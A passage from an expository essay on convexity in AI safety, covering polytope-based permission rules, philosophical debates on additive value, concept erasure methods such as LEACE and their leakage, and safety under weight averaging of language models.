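The strip is convex, but it contains the midpoint (0, 0), which doesn't correspond to any yes-or-no case. Such points can represent real cases if authorization comes in degrees. If a patient consents to the release of half her record, then a = 0, and releasing all of it gives r − a = 1, which the strip permits. A tighter limit, such as r − a ≤ 0.5, would forbid this and fit the four original cases just as well, so the designer can't use those cases to choose between the limits. Releasing exactly half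 the record may still be wrong if she consented to share her allergies and the assistant sends her psychiatric notes.

### From two facets to 512

A polytope can represent any rule at all about yes-or-no features. With n features, the possible cases are the corners of an n-dimensional cube, where each coordinate is +1 or −1. Pick any corner v and compute v·x for every corner x. Each coordinate on which x agrees with v adds 1, and each on which they differ subtracts 1, so the total is n at v itself and at most n − 2 at any other corner. The inequality v·x ≤ n − 1 therefore cuts off v alone. A designer can add one such facet for every unacceptable corner and keep all the acceptable ones. (The counts here leave out the sides of the cube, which every case satisfies anyway.)

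It follows that no corner lies in the convex hull of the others. Assuming convexity is therefore harmless for yes-or-no features, but also useless. Every possible rule is consistent with the assumption, so it can't help classify untested cases. If a designer took the convex hull of 100 acceptable cases, as CoCoRL does with feature expectations, it would contain only those 100 corners.

Classifiers with fewer facets can generalize, so it matters how few facets a rule needs. Mathematicians call this minimum the rule's relaxation complexity. *Efficient MIP Techniques for Computing the Relaxation Complexity* (2022) credits Jeroslow with proving that 2ⁿ⁻¹ facets always suffice. This is because the corners form 2ⁿ⁻¹ pairs whose members differ only in the first feature, and one facet can cut off either one member of a pair or both.

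Some rules need all 2ⁿ⁻¹. Suppose that a case is acceptable only if an even number of n conditions hold. The hospital rule is of this kind for n = 2, because either both conditions hold (authorized and released) or neither does. For any n, half the corners are unacceptable, and each needs its own facet:

1. Suppose that one facet, w·x ≤ b, cuts off two unacceptable corners p and q. An odd number of conditions hold at each, so p and q differ in at least two coordinates.
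2. Choose one of those coordinates and exchange the two entries there, to get new corners p′ and q′. This changes one condition at each corner, so an even number now hold and both new corners are acceptable.
3. The exchange leaves the sum unchanged, so p′ + q′ = p + q. Therefore w·p′ + w·q′ = w·p + w·q, which is more than 2b.
4. At least one of w·p′ and w·q′ must then exceed b, so the facet also cuts off an acceptable corner, which it must not do.

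Ten conditions give 2⁹ = 512 facets. *Lower Bounds on the Sizes of Integer Programs Without Additional Variables* (2013) uses a more general version of this argument. If the segment between two excluded points meets the convex hull of the permitted points, no single facet can exclude both.

Most real permissions are simpler. Suppose a hospital should release a record exactly when nine requirements are met, such as a valid identity and the patient's consent. Let c₁, …, c₉ be 1 for each requirement that the request meets and 0 otherwise, and let R be 1 if the assistant releases the record and 0 if it does not. Two facets again suffice:

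9R ≤ c₁ + … + c₉ and c₁ + … + c₉ ≤ 8 + R.

The first forbids a release unless all nine requirements are met, and the second forbids withholding when they are.

| Rule | Yes-or-no features | Facets needed |
|---|---|---|
| Never release | any number | 1 |
| Release exactly when the requester is authorized | 2 | 2 |
| Release exactly when nine requirements are met | 10 | 2 |
| An even number of ten conditions must hold | 10 | 512 |

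So the number of features is a poor guide to how complicated the region has to be. The region needs more facets when changing one feature reverses the verdict more often, and under the even-number rule every such change reverses it. SaP's best results against attacks used about 20 to 30 facets, which would be plenty for many checklists but far too few for the even-number rule, at least if SaP's features were these ten conditions.

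### When the middle is unacceptable

More facets can't help if features are graded and the cases in the middle are unacceptable. Suppose a parent asks an assistant how much of a medicine to give a child. The assistant can give complete instructions, including the dose, the time between doses and the daily maximum, or it can give none and refer the parent to a pharmacist. Both answers may be acceptable. Giving half the instructions may not be, because a parent who knows the dose but not the daily maximum could give the child too much.

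Let x be the share of the instructions that the answer includes, so that the referral is at 0 and the complete answer is at 1. If both points satisfy a facet's inequality, so does x = 0.5. Any polytope that permits the referral and the complete answer therefore also permits the half answer, however many facets it has.

The designer then has to choose between the two errors of a convex model. A region from 0 to 1 permits dangerous partial answers, and collecting more examples of good referrals and good instructions would not remove them. A region around one end excludes those answers but also excludes the other acceptable option. An assistant that always refers is little use to a parent at night when the pharmacy is closed. One that always gives instructions will do so even when it doesn't know the child's weight.

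Trying to balance helpfulness and caution naturally leads to partial answers. A model that learns to include only some detail may drop the warnings along with other details. A system that tosses a coin between the referral and the complete answer never gives a partial one, so mixing acceptable behaviors by coin toss can be safe even when averaging them pointwise is not.

### Reasons that change direction

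A single half-space cannot represent the hospital rule. It gives each act a score w₁a + w₂r and compares that score with a threshold. Changing the response from "withhold" to "release" therefore changes the score by 2w₂, whoever is asking. But releasing the record should make the act better when the requester is the surgeon and worse when it is the marketing company, and no value of w₂ does both.

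In *The additive fallacy*, Kagan (1988) criticizes moral arguments that assume a feature makes the same difference everywhere. In *The Significance of Value Additivity*, Brown (2020) illustrates the problem with an argument by James Rachels. One man drowns his cousin, and another finds his cousin drowning and lets him die. The two men seem equally bad. Rachels concludes that the distinction between killing and letting die, by itself, makes no moral difference in euthanasia either. This follows only if the distinction makes the same difference in both settings, which Kagan disputes.

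Brown also discusses a view of Kant's that has the same structure as the hospital rule. On this view, it is better for a virtuous person to be happy than unhappy, but the reverse is true for a vicious person, so no single fixed value for happiness can account for both cases.

Jonathan Dancy's holism about reasons is the broader claim that a consideration that favors an act in one case may count against it, or not count at all, in another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) gives the example of a funny remark. Its humor may be a reason to make it, but may be no reason at all if the remark is also offensive. A receptive audience is an "enabler", which lets the humor count as a reason but is not itself a reason. Similarly, authorization in the hospital lets a request for the record count as a reason to release it.

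Some philosophers reply that the real reason is the whole combination of facts, such as "the remark is funny, inoffensive and welcome", which can have the same force wherever it occurs. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, a reason that includes so many facts may rarely recur, so past cases give less guidance about new ones.

Brown defends a more exact version of the reply. He argues that apparent counterexamples to additivity usually count some parts of a situation twice, and that values can add up if the parts do not overlap. His parts are propositions, and the smallest ones each rule out a single possibility. Suppose each acceptable act in the hospital has a value of +1 and each unacceptable one −1. Give the following values to ruling out each act:

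| Proposition | Value |
|---|---|
| It is not the case that an authorized requester is refused | +1 |
| It is not the case that an unauthorized requester gets the record | +1 |
| It is not the case that an authorized requester gets the record | −1 |
| It is not the case that an unauthorized requester is refused | −1 |

If the surgeon gets the record, every proposition except the third is true, and their values add up to 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. If the surgeon is refused, every proposition except the first is true, for a total of 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. The totals for the other two acts are also right.

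This restores additivity, but it requires one number for every possible case, or 1,024 numbers for ten yes-or-no features. Each number has to come from a judgment about some case, so the additive form no longer helps anyone predict verdicts they haven't already given. Brown himself concludes that this kind of additivity barely constrains the values of whole situations. In *Is value additive?*, Schwarz also defends the view that a thing's total goodness is the sum of the goodness of its features.

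Dancy, a moral particularist, doubts that morality depends on general principles. His opponents answer that a reason can count for an act in one context and against it in another in a regular way, and the hospital rule is a simple example. The geometry supports them if the list of features is fixed, because any rule about n yes-or-no features needs at most 2ⁿ⁻¹ facets and so can be written down, even if it is long. But a particularist could reply that nobody can list in advance every feature that might matter, and the facet count doesn't refute that.

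### Adding interaction features

A designer can often fix the problem by adding a feature that combines existing ones, such as z = a × r. In the hospital example, z is +1 for both acceptable acts and −1 for both unacceptable ones, so the inequality z ≥ 0 expresses the whole rule. Statisticians call z an interaction term. The same method reduces the 512 facets for ten conditions to one, because the product of all ten coordinates is +1 exactly when an even number of conditions hold.

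It also works for the dosing instructions. The feature z = x(1 − x) is 0 for the referral and the complete answer but 0.25 for the half answer. Requiring z ≤ 0.05 permits only answers that include less than about 5% or more than about 95% of the instructions. On a graph of x and z, the midpoint of the two good answers is (0.5, 0), which is permitted but which no real answer occupies. (The rule could still fail if the missing 5% is the daily maximum, so a feature for that particular omission would be better.)

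But the number of possible interactions grows quickly with the number of features. Ten features have 45 pairs but 1,013 products of two or more features. A designer who includes only pairs cannot express the ten-condition rule with a single facet. A hidden state with 4,096 numbers has about 8.4 million pairs, and with so many features, a classifier can fit its training examples using combinations unrelated to the actual rule.

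Language models may compute some interactions on their own. The post *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?* discusses evidence that linear probes can detect whether exactly one of two features is present (their XOR). If a model's hidden state contains the XOR of "authorized" and "released", one flat boundary can separate the cases where the two match from the cases where they differ. A model that represents two features linearly automatically represents "both are present" too, but XOR takes an extra direction. The number of XORs grows exponentially with the number of features, so no model could give each one a separate direction. The post considers whether the XORs that probes find are useful to the model or are side effects of other computations. If they are side effects, a designer cannot rely on a model to represent the XOR that a given permission needs.

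### A separate region for each context

Another repair is to learn one convex region per context. The region is the half-space r ≥ 0 for authorized requesters and the half-space r ≤ 0 for everyone else. Their union across contexts is not convex, but the system never has to blend a case from one context with a case from the other. A designer can also read and correct one context's rule without changing the others.

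Using a separate region for each context needs more data, because examples from one context no longer help with another. Five yes-or-no facts about the requester create 32 contexts, so a dataset the size of CASE-Bench, split evenly, would have about 28 examples for each. The approach also works only if the region within each context is convex. Giving a parent only half the dosing instructions, for example, is still unsafe, so that context would need two regions.

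The system must also recognize the context, and people can lie about who they are. Suppose the system estimates a probability p that the requester is authorized. If wrongly withholding the record does 1 unit of harm and wrongly releasing it does 9, the expected harm is p for withholding and 9(1 − p) for releasing, so releasing is better only if p is above 0.9. At p = 0.5, the system should withhold the record or check the requester's identity. If it averaged the two contexts' rules and sent half the record, it could give a marketing company half of a patient's history, or leave a surgeon without the half she needs.

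*Privacy Conductor* (2026) enforces contextual rules in the system that retrieves documents instead of leaving this kind of decision to the language model. Its premise is that limiting what the model receives is more reliable than constraining how the model uses it. Training a model to reason about context also reduces inappropriate disclosure, but the model still decides. A record that the model never receives cannot appear in its answer, although an overly strict retrieval rule will also keep the record from the surgeon.

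## Erasing a concept from a model's representations

Sometimes a designer wants a model not to make a distinction. A hiring system, for example, should ignore an applicant's gender, even though a language model can often infer it from the application. Concept erasure edits a model's hidden states so that a chosen property can no longer be read from them. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) does this by giving every group the same average hidden state. The blend here is the average of all the hidden states in a group. It matters how much two groups can still differ once their averages agree.

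### When linear predictors learn nothing

*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) defines when a model's hidden states "linearly guard" a concept. A linear predictor of the concept computes a score Wx + b from a hidden state x, and a loss function measures how wrong the score is. The hidden states linearly guard the concept if no linear predictor has a lower expected loss than the best constant score. This must hold for every non-negative loss that is convex in the score, such as squared error or the logarithmic loss that most classifiers use in training.

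Belrose and colleagues prove that hidden states linearly guard a concept exactly when every class has the same mean. To show that equal means are enough, they use Jensen's inequality, by which the average of a convex function is at least its value at the average. Let m be the shared mean, and let L(s, z) be the loss for score s when the true class is z.

1. Within class z, Jensen's inequality gives E[L(Wx + b, z)] ≥ L(E[Wx + b], z).
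2. The score is linear in x, so its average within the class is Wm + b.
3. The expected loss within class z is therefore at least L(Wm + b, z).
4. The score Wm + b is the same for every class, so averaging over the classes gives the expected loss of a constant score. The predictor cannot do better than the best constant.

The proof of the converse starts from the best constant score under the logarithmic loss. If the class means differ, the loss has a nonzero slope in the weights W at that point, so a small change in W lowers the loss.

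This proof assumes that the loss is a convex function of the score. The hidden states of either class need not form a convex set or have any other particular shape. The proof still connects to the half-spaces of earlier sections, because two classes with the same mean have convex hulls that share that point, so no half-space can contain one class and exclude the other.

### How LEACE edits a hidden state

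LEACE equalizes the class means in three steps.

1. It subtracts the overall mean μ from the hidden state and "whitens" the result, which means rescaling and mixing the coordinates until they are uncorrelated and each has variance one.
2. It keeps only the part of the whitened state that lies along directions in which the class means differ. With two classes there is at most one such direction, and with k classes at most k − 1.
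3. It reverses the whitening and subtracts the result from the original hidden state.

If S is the whitening matrix and P is the projection in step 2, the edited state is x − S⁻¹PS(x − μ). This edit makes the smallest average squared change of any affine edit that equalizes the means.

For example, suppose a hidden state has two coordinates, u and v, each with mean zero and variance one, and a correlation of 0.6. The class means differ only in u. Setting u to zero would change it by an average squared amount of 1. LEACE instead replaces u with 0.6v, the best linear estimate of u from v, so the state (2, 1) becomes (0.6, 1). This reduces the average squared change to 1 − 0.6² = 0.64. Since v has the same mean in both classes, 0.6v does too.

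Belrose and colleagues tested LEACE on hidden states that BERT, an older language model, produced from short biographies. After LEACE removed gender, logistic regression could predict it no better than chance. The accuracy of a classifier that predicted people's professions fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. The typical gap between its accuracy for women and for men in the same profession fell from 19.8 to 8.4 percentage points. But when the researchers retrained the classifier on the edited states, the gap rose to 15.8 points.

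Erasing only the linear information about a concept can have a large effect on what a language model does, even if other traces of the concept remain. When Belrose and colleagues used LEACE to remove parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from the input to every layer of LLaMA 7B, the model's prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. Removing the same number of random directions left the loss at 0.69.

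### LEACE and the hospital rule

Under the hospital rule, an act is acceptable when a = r, where a is +1 if the requester is authorized and −1 if not, and r is +1 if the record is released and −1 if it is withheld. Suppose the four cases are equally common and a designer wants to erase the verdict. Acceptable and unacceptable acts both have mean (0, 0), so LEACE finds no difference between the means to remove and changes nothing. But a classifier that can multiply a by r still recovers the verdict perfectly.

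Even a linear classifier can beat chance here. The rule "acceptable if a + r ≥ 1" is right in three of the four cases, while a constant answer is right in two. This is consistent with the theorem, because the share of wrong answers is not convex in the score. Training with the logarithmic loss would not find this rule, since the best weights under that loss are zero. A developer who trained a probe this way would see it perform at chance and might conclude that the verdict had been erased from the representation.

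Within a single context, the means differ, and a linear probe that uses only r gives the correct verdict every time. The probe's sign for authorized requesters is the opposite of its sign for unauthorized ones.

A designer could instead equalize the means within each context. In this example, that removes r altogether. The verdict is then unreadable, but so is the assistant's decision to release or withhold the record.

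### A chest tube hidden behind a diagnosis

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem in 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. Suppose the hospital wants to share hidden states computed from the X-rays so that other researchers can detect collapsed lungs, but doesn't want to reveal which patients had a chest tube, because a tube indicates past treatment. Chest tubes and collapsed lungs are closely related. About 88% of the images with a tube also show a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of the others.

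Anyone who knows the diagnosis can therefore guess a lot about the tube without seeing the hidden states. He and colleagues distinguish this guessing from "conditional leakage", which is what the hidden states reveal about the tube among patients with the same diagnosis. They measure conditional leakage with AUROC, the probability that a classifier scores a random image with a tube higher than a random image without one, which is 0.5 for a classifier that guesses at random.

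After LEACE, the shared states passed two common checks. A linear probe for the tube scored exactly 0.5 on the data used to fit LEACE, as the theorem guarantees. On new data, the strongest attack without access to the diagnosis scored 0.804, less than the 0.886 available from the diagnosis alone. But an attack that also had the diagnosis scored 0.771 within diagnosis groups.

Some of this leakage is unavoidable if a linear probe can still detect collapsed lungs. Suppose half of all patients have a collapsed lung, 90% of those patients and 10% of the others have a tube, and one feature is 1 for a collapsed lung and 0 otherwise. The feature averages 0.9 for patients with tubes and 0.1 for the rest, and LEACE has to equalize these averages. If it keeps the feature and shifts it equally in both diagnosis groups, patients with tubes must end up 0.8 lower than patients without tubes who have the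 same diagnosis. Anyone who knows the diagnosis can then tell from the feature whether a patient has a tube. He and colleagues prove more generally that if the task and the erased concept are associated, hidden states with the same mean whether or not the concept is present either lose their linear information about the task or leak the concept linearly within at least one task group.

The shift also makes treated collapsed lungs harder to detect. In the example, a treated patient with a collapsed lung ends up at 0.2, close to the 0 of a healthy patient without a tube. Similarly, in the X-rays after LEACE, a linear probe had an AUROC of 0.808 when distinguishing untreated collapsed lungs from images with neither condition, but only 0.614 for treated ones.

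He and colleagues therefore proposed a version of LEACE that equalizes the means within each diagnosis instead of overall.

| AUROC on new X-rays | No erasure | LEACE | LEACE within each diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tube, diagnosis unknown | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Tube, within each diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Tube, within each diagnosis, linear attacker | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Collapsed lung, linear probe | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
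| Collapsed lung, nonlinear probe | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

The new version restored most of the linear probe's ability to detect collapsed lungs, but it did not reduce conditional leakage. The attacks that reached about 0.77 were mostly nonlinear, and neither version of LEACE protects against nonlinear attacks. The linear guarantee also covers only the data used for fitting, which included few patients with a tube but no collapsed lung.

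He and colleagues repeated the experiment with four image models and 85 pairs of attributes in celebrity photographs, such as smiling and high cheekbones. LEACE left 91.5% to 97.3% of the conditional leakage. But most of these pairs were weakly associated, and attackers did about as well without knowing the second attribute. The photograph results are therefore mainly evidence that nonlinear classifiers can recover what LEACE hides from linear ones. The X-ray results are better evidence that context matters.

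### A separate probe for each class

The linear attacker in that study used a single set of weights for both diagnoses, so it would fail on the hospital rule, where the useful direction reverses between contexts. In *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, Pont and Garth (2026) trained a separate linear probe within each task class, which would succeed on the hospital rule.

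The experiments used four datasets, each with a classification task and a concept to erase. The first task was to tell land birds from waterbirds, and the concept was the background of the photograph. The second was to tell surgeons from nurses, and the concept was the person's gender. The third was to tell tweets that mention another user from tweets that do not, and the concept was the tweet's dialect. The fourth was to tell toxic comments from harmless ones, and the concept was whether the comment mentioned gender or sexual orientation. In each training set, the task label and the concept matched in 88% to 95% of examples.

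Pont and Garth measured leakage as twice a probe's balanced accuracy minus one, so 0% is chance and 100% is perfect. LEACE reduced leakage to an ordinary linear probe from 42–98% to below 10% on every dataset, but the other probes still detected the concepts.

| Erased concept | Separate linear probes, before | Separate linear probes, after | Nonlinear probe, before | Nonlinear probe, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
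| Background | 85.7% | 72.4% | 79.8% | 74.6% |
| Gender | 98.6% | 95.1% | 98.9% | 98.1% |
| Dialect | 61.8% | 38.1% | 56.0% | 55.1% |
| Mention of gender or orientation | 51.9% | 33.4% | 42.8% | 36.0% |

A leakage of 95.1% means that someone who knows whether a biography describes a surgeon or a nurse can infer the person's gender with about 97.5% balanced accuracy, even though the biography has passed the linear test.

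LEACE also made some of the task classifiers worse in a way that average accuracy didn't show. For the bird classifier, overall accuracy fell only from 89.0% to 85.7%, but accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background fell from 56.5% to 13.7%, far below the 50% expected from random guessing.

Pont and Garth's own method first transforms the hidden states to separate the task from the concept, then applies LEACE or another eraser. With LEACE, it preserved the task better, raising the bird classifier's accuracy on the worst combination to 74.5%. It also reduced leakage to the separate linear probes from 72.4% to 60.8%, but the nonlinear probe detected the background slightly better than before, at 78.6%.

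### Matching whole distributions

Guarding against nonlinear classifiers requires the groups to have the same distribution, not just the same average. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, train a projection that keeps a chosen number of dimensions and makes the groups' distributions in those dimensions as similar as possible. To measure how much two groups differ, they add the average similarity within each group and subtract twice the average similarity between the groups. The similarity of two points x and y is exp(−|x − y|²/2σ²), where σ sets how quickly it falls with distance. With enough data, the result is zero only if the distributions are identical.

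This comparison detects the hospital verdict, which LEACE missed. Suppose the projection can keep only one dimension. If it keeps a + r, the acceptable acts are at 2 and −2 and both unacceptable acts are at 0, so the distributions have equal means but still differ. They match only if the projection keeps a alone or r alone.

Saillenfest and Lemberger tested the method on the same kind of BERT representations of biographies, which have 768 dimensions. Applying LEACE first made the nonlinear erasure stronger. Keeping 150 dimensions reduced the accuracy of a nonlinear gender classifier from 99.4% to 55.9%, close to the 53.5% expected without any information about gender. But profession accuracy also fell, from 80.0% to 65.5%. With 50 dimensions, both accuracies were 54.1%. The method did less well on tweets, where two earlier nonlinear methods hid the author's dialect better and preserved more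 information about whether the tweet was happy or sad. A linear projection can only delete whole directions, so if a concept has a complicated nonlinear encoding, the method has to delete many directions that also carry other information.

### How much information must erasure remove?

*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives an upper bound on the information that can survive perfect erasure, which makes the edited states statistically independent of the concept. The edited states can hold at most H(X|A) bits about the original states X, where H(X|A) is the uncertainty about X that remains once the concept A is known. In the hospital example, the four equally likely cases contain two bits of information, and the verdict accounts for one bit. An eraser can therefore keep at most one bit, and it reaches this limit by keeping only a or only r.

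More generally, if the original states determine the concept, the bound requires an eraser to lose at least as much information as the concept contains, which is one bit for an evenly split yes-or-no concept. An eraser can reach the bound when each state in one group can be paired with an equally likely state in the other, because it can then give both states in a pair the same new label. If one group is evenly divided between two states and the other is divided nine to one, no such pairing exists. An eraser can still remove the concept perfectly by randomizing some of the labels, but it then loses more information than the bound requires.

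Information preserved in this sense may not be useful. If all states are equally likely, any pairing reaches the bound, even one that gives a male surgeon and a female teacher the same label. Someone who knew the gender could still tell which biography the label stood for, but a profession classifier given only the label could not.

In experiments with artificial data, LEACE preserved most of the information but left the concept recoverable, while earlier nonlinear methods erased the concept but lost most of the other information. The paper's pairing method erased the concept completely and reached the bound when the groups had matching distributions. It lost a little more information on real text representations, probably because it had to estimate the distributions from limited data.

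### Rebuilding the original state

In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) train two networks together. An encoder turns a hidden state x into an edited state z, and a decoder tries to rebuild x from z and the value of the concept. Training reduces the rebuilding error and penalizes statistical dependence between z and the concept. Because the decoder receives the concept separately, z can omit it but must keep the rest of the information in x.

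Their main theorem is that if the decoder rebuilds x perfectly and z is independent of the concept C, then z contains exactly H(X|C) bits about x, which is the bound from the previous section. No classifier can then predict C from z better than chance, and no other deterministic edit that is independent of C preserves more information. The hospital example satisfies the theorem's conditions, since the encoder keeps a and the decoder multiplies a by the verdict to get r.

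The theorem assumes that the concept is independent of everything else the designer wants to preserve, which is rarely true of gender and profession. It also describes an ideal result that training might not reach. In a simulation, Simai and colleagues gradually made the concept depend on one of three other factors. A nonlinear probe for the concept performed near chance throughout. As the dependence grew, the edited states preserved less information about that factor but almost all the information about the other two.

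On the BERT biographies, the new method reduced gender accuracy to about 56% while keeping profession accuracy at about 74%. At a similar level of erasure, an earlier nonlinear method called Obliviator kept profession accuracy at about 61%, even when trained with profession labels, which the new method did not use. The studies in the table below used different classifiers and data splits, so small differences between their results mean little.

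| Method | What it tries to equalize between men and women | Gender accuracy, nonlinear classifier | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | nothing | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| LEACE | means | 99.0% (surgeons and nurses only) | 77.3% |
| Density matching, 150 dimensions | distributions | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| Density matching, 50 dimensions | distributions | 54.1% | 54.1% |
| Encoder and decoder | distributions | about 56% | about 74% |

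LEACE does the least damage because it removes the least information. The newer method performs nonlinear erasure without destroying most of the useful information, but it still lowers accuracy by several percentage points.

### Recovering a concept from its context

Even perfect nonlinear erasure protects only against someone who sees only the edited state. Suppose the hospital keeps a and deletes r. The edited state is then independent of the verdict, so no classifier can extract the verdict from it. But a person with access to the hospital's outgoing mail knows whether the assistant sent the record, which is r, and can multiply it by the stored a to get the verdict exactly.

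He and colleagues prove that this problem is unavoidable whenever the task and the erased concept are associated. If the edited states are independent of the concept but contain any information about the task, someone who knows the task label can learn something about the concept from them. A designer therefore has to decide which contexts an attacker, or a later part of the same system, might have information about. Erasing the concept within each of those contexts is a different goal from erasing it overall, and may require deleting something the system needs.

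A linear probe that performs at chance is weak evidence that a model can no longer make a disallowed distinction. On the data used to fit LEACE, it is no evidence at all, because LEACE guarantees chance performance there. He and colleagues recommend testing with nonlinear classifiers on new data and reporting the results separately for each context. In the hospital, checking authorized and unauthorized requests separately would reveal the verdict immediately.

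Better probes still cannot prove that a concept is gone. Belrose and colleagues point out that hidden states could in principle encode a concept cryptographically, so that no practical classifier would find it. They also leave open whether a network trained with LEACE applied would learn to encode the erased concept nonlinearly. If disclosure would cause serious harm, the designer should also restrict who can use the hidden states, or keep the sensitive information out of the model's input.

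## Averaging the weights of two safe models

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. Unlike its hidden states, they don't change with the input. Developers can merge two trained models by averaging each weight in one with the corresponding weight in the other, and the resulting model takes no more compute to run than either original. They might use this to combine a model tuned for medicine with one tuned for safety without further training. The convexity question here is whether merging two safe models always gives a safe model.

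The simplest way to merge two models is linear interpolation. If the parent models have weights θ₁ and θ₂, the merged model has weights (1 − λ)θ₁ + λθ₂, where λ is between 0 and 1. Both parent models need the same architecture, so that every weight in one has a counterpart in the other.

### Two good networks with a useless average

A network's output is not linear in its weights, so averaging two networks' weights does not average their behavior. For example, a network with two hidden units can compute the absolute value of x by adding ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x). A second network with the same units in the opposite order computes the same function. The weights into the hidden units are (1, −1) in the first network and (−1, 1) in the second. Their average is (0, 0), so the merged network outputs zero for every input.

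Any layer can be reordered like this. Song and Zheng (2026) point out in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* that a network with L hidden layers of n units each has (n!)^L equivalent orderings. A single layer of ten units has more than 3.6 million. They also describe the best solutions of a large network as a connected and often convex set, but that can hold only among solutions whose hidden units are in compatible orders.

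### Why a common ancestor helps

Models fine-tuned from the same pretrained network usually avoid this problem. They start with their hidden units in the same order, and fine-tuning changes the weights too little to reorder them. Their weights also stay close together, which limits how high the loss can be at the midpoint. Suppose the loss never curves downward more sharply than some constant β, meaning that adding (β/2)|θ|² to it makes it convex.

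1. At the midpoint m, that convex function is at most the average of its values at θ₁ and θ₂.
2. The average of |θ₁|² and |θ₂|² exceeds |m|² by |θ₁ − θ₂|²/4.
3. The loss at m is therefore at most the average of the parents' losses plus β|θ₁ − θ₂|²/8.

Song and Zheng give this bound for the training loss, but it holds for any measure of harm that is smooth enough. If both models are below a harm limit by at least β|θ₁ − θ₂|²/8, every model on the line between them is within the limit. Halving the distance between the two models cuts the required margin to a quarter. However, β is hard to estimate for a network with billions of weights, and no such β exists for a measure that jumps, such as whether the model refuses a request.

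Two models have linear mode connectivity if the loss along the line between their weights never rises noticeably above that of the worse parent. If harm never rises above the worse parent's level at all, every model on the line meets any harm limit that both parents meet. But a common ancestor does not guarantee this. Song and Zheng describe research in which some combinations of specialist models failed badly under every merging method tested. Differences between the parents' hidden states predicted these failures much better than conflicts between their weights did.

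### Which merges test convexity?

Merging two models can test whether the acceptable set is convex only if both models are acceptable. If one is unsafe, the line between them has to leave the safe set somewhere, whatever the set's shape. Measurements along that line can still show how quickly safety disappears, which matters to a developer who wants to merge a safety-trained model with one that has had no safety training.

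Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025) studied lines of this kind in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*. Instruction tuning is the further training that turns a base model into an assistant, but it also makes models overconfident. Merging the tuned model back toward its base can correct some of this overconfidence, and sometimes makes the model more accurate than either parent. To check the effect on safety, they tested nine merges each for Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-2.5-7B on ToxiGen, which measures how well a model avoids toxic text (higher is safer), and WMDP, which measures hazardous knowledge (lower is safer).

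| Weight on the tuned model | Gemma, ToxiGen | Gemma, WMDP | Qwen, ToxiGen | Qwen, WMDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 43.2 | 56.2 | 60.3 | 60.8 |
| 0.1 | 43.2 | 57.2 | 59.3 | 60.8 |
| 0.5 | 43.3 | 58.8 | 58.5 | 62.1 |
| 0.7 | 54.6 | 58.5 | 58.3 | 62.5 |
| 0.9 | 58.2 | 58.3 | 58.1 | 62.1 |
| 1 (tuned model) | 86.4 | 56.4 | 82.8 | 58.4 |

On ToxiGen, moving the weights a tenth of the way from the tuned model back to the base model (a weight of 0.9 on the tuned model) erased about two-thirds of Gemma's improvement over the base model and all of Qwen's. A test of ordinary ability would not have shown this. In the main experiments, a Gemma merge with the same weight followed 76.2% of instructions correctly, compared with 77.1% for the tuned model. Hu and colleagues found that a weight of 0.5 worked well across their accuracy and calibration benchmarks, but at that weight Gemma's toxicity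 score was almost the same as the base model's.

The toxicity results are weak evidence about convexity because the base model has no safety training. The hazardous-knowledge scores come closer to testing it, since Gemma's two endpoints score almost the same. If the limit were 57, both endpoints would pass and all nine merges would fail. These scores don't quite support Hu and colleagues' conclusion that no merge is less safe than the base model, but the differences are small enough that they could be noise. Merging also improved Gemma's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, so the extra hazardous knowledge may just be part of a general improvement.

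### Merging models that are all fairly safe

Two papers with the same main title come closer to testing convexity. In *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) started from Aya 23 8B, a multilingual model that its developers had not optimized for safety. They trained one version on general-purpose data and another on safety data, then merged the two. Before merging, both versions gave far fewer harmful responses than the original model. They ran the experiment once with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate good responses, and once with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains it on pairs of better and worse responses.

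Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, instead started from two instruction-tuned models, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. They used DPO to train five versions of each, one each for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and two for combinations of these. Higher scores on SaladBench indicate safer models.

| Study and measure | Least safe parent | Safest parent | Weight average |
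|---|---|---|---|
| Aakanksha and colleagues, reduction in harmful responses, fine-tuning | 41.4% | 64.4% | 49.1% |
| Aakanksha and colleagues, reduction in harmful responses, DPO | 39.2% | 68.2% | 48.6% |
| Yang and colleagues, SaladBench, Llama | 89.8 | 92.4 | 91.7 |
| Yang and colleagues, SaladBench, Mistral | 74.8 | 85.4 | 81.5 |

In all four cases, the plain weight average was safer than the least safe parent, so these results are consistent with convexity. They are less reassuring for a developer who sets a stricter limit. In the DPO experiment on Aya, a model trained on general data gave 39.2% fewer harmful responses than the original but may still have given too many.

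Aakanksha and colleagues also merged models that had each learned from both safety and general data in a single language, so all the parents had safety training. The merged models produced up to 6.6% fewer harmful responses than a model trained on all the languages together. That comparison favors merging over mixing the data, but it doesn't show whether the merged models were as safe as each of their parents.

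Some of the more elaborate merges in Yang and colleagues' study were less safe than every parent. On Llama, the TIES method scored 89.1 on SaladBench and its variant DELLA-TIES scored 88.0. These scores do not refute convexity, because neither method computes a convex combination. TIES discards small changes to the weights and, where the parents' changes to a weight have opposite signs, keeps only those in the dominant direction. The merged model can therefore lie outside the convex hull of the parents.

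Yang and colleagues tested whether merging models works better than training one model on all the data. Their measure was the average relative improvement in helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness over the starting model.

| Method | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Best data mixture | 10.2% | 1.5% |
| Plain weight average | 7.4% | 0.0% |
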